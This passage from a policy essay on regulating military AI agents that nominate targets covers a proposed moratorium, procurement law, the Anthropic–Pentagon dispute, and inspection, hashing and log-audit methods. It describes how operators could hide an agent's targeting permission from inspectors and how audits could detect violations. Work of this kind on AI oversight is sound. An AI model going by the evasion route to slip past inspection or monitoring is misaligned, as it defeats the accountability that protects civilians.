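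Human Rights Watch complains that the REAIM documents and similar declarations go no further than "responsibility", an abstract word that can obscure duties states already have. This criticism is fair, because an army could call its use of the vehicle agent responsible without saying how long officers look at each nomination. Some states also told the Secretary-General that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the work.

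Still, even before anyone agrees on a ban, governments could promise in voluntary talks to publish which targeting tasks they give to agents and what a person has to check. Outsiders cannot argue for a limit on target nomination if they don't know which armies use agents for it.

### A moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting

Human Rights Watch has made the clearest proposal for the agents that the CCW leaves out. In its briefing for the June exchanges, it joined Stop Killer Robots in calling on states to immediately stop using any AI system, including generative AI, as the basis for targeting decisions, and to immediately disclose what role AI plays in their use of force. The briefing covers decision support but not autonomous weapons, because Human Rights Watch wants a treaty for those.

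The moratorium would last until states had dealt with unreliable data, excessive speed and unpredictable behaviour. They would also have to stop using data gathered in violation of human rights or other international law, and be open about how they use AI systems and what the effects are. Finally, they would have to ensure that decisions about life and death are not automated in practice, and that people always make them deliberately and with enough information.

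That condition, which the CCW's definition lacks, addresses approval given without review. An officer who accepts 200 nominations a shift without opening a file has in practice automated the decision, even if the procedure requires human approval.

Human Rights Watch gives three main reasons for stopping now: armed forces are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them, the systems speed up attacks until precautions become difficult, and they can weaken the judgment they are supposed to support. The evidence for the third reason is mixed, since the West Point cadets usually resisted wrong advice that they could check. The argument about testing is stronger, because agents undermine many standard test methods.

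Each government would have to impose the moratorium on itself, and could easily use the word "basis" to evade it. A drafter could prevent this by requiring the file on each target to contain enough evidence to justify the attack without the agent's output. For the launcher in the wood, the file might hold the radar track of the launch and a drone picture that an analyst had examined. If the file held only a grid reference once the agent's assessment was removed, the agent was the basis for the decision.

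### National law and procurement

A legislature can act without waiting for other countries, and it can regulate agents that no treaty covers. For example, it could forbid its armed forces from spending money on an agent that nominates targets in inhabited areas unless the agent has passed certain trials. In the United States, the Department of War's waiver board also could not waive a statute.

The law would bind only one country's forces. If an ally shares a target list that its agent produced, the officers who receive it may not know that a machine chose the targets. A good law would therefore cover how a target was found as well as who owns the software. Legislators also cannot easily enforce a rule if the armed forces classify how they interpret it.

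Procurement rules are quicker to write. A defence ministry could refuse to buy an agent unless the supplier keeps the model version fixed, records each tool the agent calls, puts the geographical limits in ordinary code and allows auditors to rerun old cases. But these rules would not cover agents that soldiers build themselves on a general platform, as staff in many Pentagon offices can already do.

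A ministry can also use its buying power to remove limits. The January memo required contracts to permit "any lawful use", so a supplier that wanted to exclude a particular lawful use could not accept the standard terms.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to hold to such a limit by refusing to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the company be labelled a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work. He quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

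Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that month that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. He did not rule out such weapons permanently and accepted that they might one day matter for national defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in the ways Anthropic feared, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out.

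Both sides had a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a company can change its terms at any time. On the other hand, the company knows its model's faults better than most customers do, and manufacturers often refuse to support uses they consider unsafe.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals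 court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning is a problem for anyone who hopes that companies will enforce limits. To stop a customer from using a model in a prohibited way, a company needs some control over the model, such as training it to refuse or withholding updates. If that control counts as a security risk, being able to enforce its limits weakens a company's claim to the contract.

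Anthropic's limits also never covered most of the agents at issue here. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's order, and Human Rights Watch notes in its June briefing that US forces reportedly used Maven with Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. This use did not violate those limits, because people still ordered the strikes. Even a company that wanted to prohibit target nomination might be unable to see what its model was doing on a classified network.

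### Davidovic's alternative to a ban

Davidovic's argument implies a ban, but she does not campaign for one. She thinks a ban is unrealistic because these agents are "here to stay". Businesses already use them for similar work, defence companies use them to develop and test other AI, and governments are investing in them for war. She leaves open whether states should ban the agents in an ideal world, and says the answer might affect how states regulate them in practice.

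This is a prediction about politics, and the November conference gives it some support. But wide civilian use does not rule out a ban on one military use. States have banned chlorine as a weapon even though it is a common industrial chemical. Davidovic also acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have adopted agents for data fusion, so some armies may not yet depend on the technology.

Her alternative is first to stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it has no effect. An officer's signature there is "window-dressing" that distracts from measures that might work. She then recommends better testing, including attempts to make the agent fail, trials in realistic conditions, and tests of people and agents working together.

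She also wants stronger oversight of agents in use. She recommends checks that no language model interprets, and "counterfactual real-time processing", which presumably means checking during an operation how the agent's answer would change if the evidence were different. In the hostage case, a second process could give more weight to the phone call and check whether truck 4 was still the most likely. If it wasn't, the commander would learn that the agent's answer depended on one doubtful judgment.

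Davidovic wants limits on how far removed human judgment can be from the outcome. The right distance depends on whether that judgment is meant to ensure safety, responsibility or something else. If people supervise agents that supervise other agents, they will need different training, and armies will need new rules about who answers for mistakes.

Most of these steps would be worthwhile with or without a ban, and a ministry could put several of them into contracts. However, the recommendation to rely less on human judgment is risky, because an army could remove the useless approvals and neglect the tests that were supposed to replace them. It would be safer to keep the approval step until the other measures have caught errors in trials.

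### What an inspector could observe

Suppose a treaty allowed agents to summarise intelligence but not to nominate targets. An inspector visits two headquarters that run the same model on the same type of computer. The agent at the first can only write reports, while the agent at the second can also send a ranked list of targets to the strike desk. The only technical difference may be one permission in a settings file, which an operator could turn off before the inspector arrives and back on afterwards.

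Inspectors could learn more from evidence that is harder to alter. They could count the officers who review targets, read their orders and ask them to show how they handle a normal case. They could also calculate the average time available for each target. If five reviewers work 12-hour shifts and approve 2,000 targets a day, they have 1.8 minutes for each, so a claim that every target gets a half-hour review must be false.

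Inspectors could check the software itself with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. Inspectors could record the hash of an approved model, its instructions and its permissions, then compare it with the hash of the version in use months later, without seeing the secret contents again. But the comparison would not cover a second computer in another building, and an agent's memory changes too often for this method unless the force freezes it.

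### Logs and audits

A log could show which sources the agent searched, what it sent to the officer, how long the officer had the file open and what the officer decided. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, so that deleting or altering an entry visibly breaks the chain. Somebody outside the unit has to hold a copy of the latest hash, or the unit could rebuild the whole chain.

Auditors would not have to read every entry. If 2 per cent of strike files broke the rules and auditors examined 100 files at random, the chance that they would find at least one violation is:

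1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The calculation assumes that the violation is visible in the file and that the auditors can choose from all the files. It would fail if a force kept its worst cases out of the log. Auditors could guard against this by comparing the log with independent records, such as counts of munitions used.

House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school at Minab as a target. A log of this kind could have shown whether it had, and who saw the warnings about old intelligence. The log would not have prevented the strike unless commanders had expected someone to read it.

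Logs are less informative about why an agent reached its conclusion, even if they include its written reasoning. Auditors can get better evidence by rerunning the case with one item changed, as Davidovic proposes, provided the force has kept the exact model, memory and inputs.

Rival governments would be very unlikely to show each other these records, since a targeting log reveals what an army's sensors can see and which sources it trusts. The auditors would more likely be security-cleared officials from the same country, reporting to a court or a parliamentary committee. A treaty could require every member to keep logs and appoint such auditors. Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common practices for auditing, reporting and reviews after attacks. Such audits would help a country that intends to comply, but would give its enemies little reassurance.

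Foreign investigators can sometimes learn more from a weapon than from a headquarters, because they can recover weapons that land on their side. Ukrainian experts learned how the Zaporizhzhia drone worked from its wreckage and its unencrypted computer. Investigators could not examine an agent that nominates targets in this way, because it leaves no wreckage.
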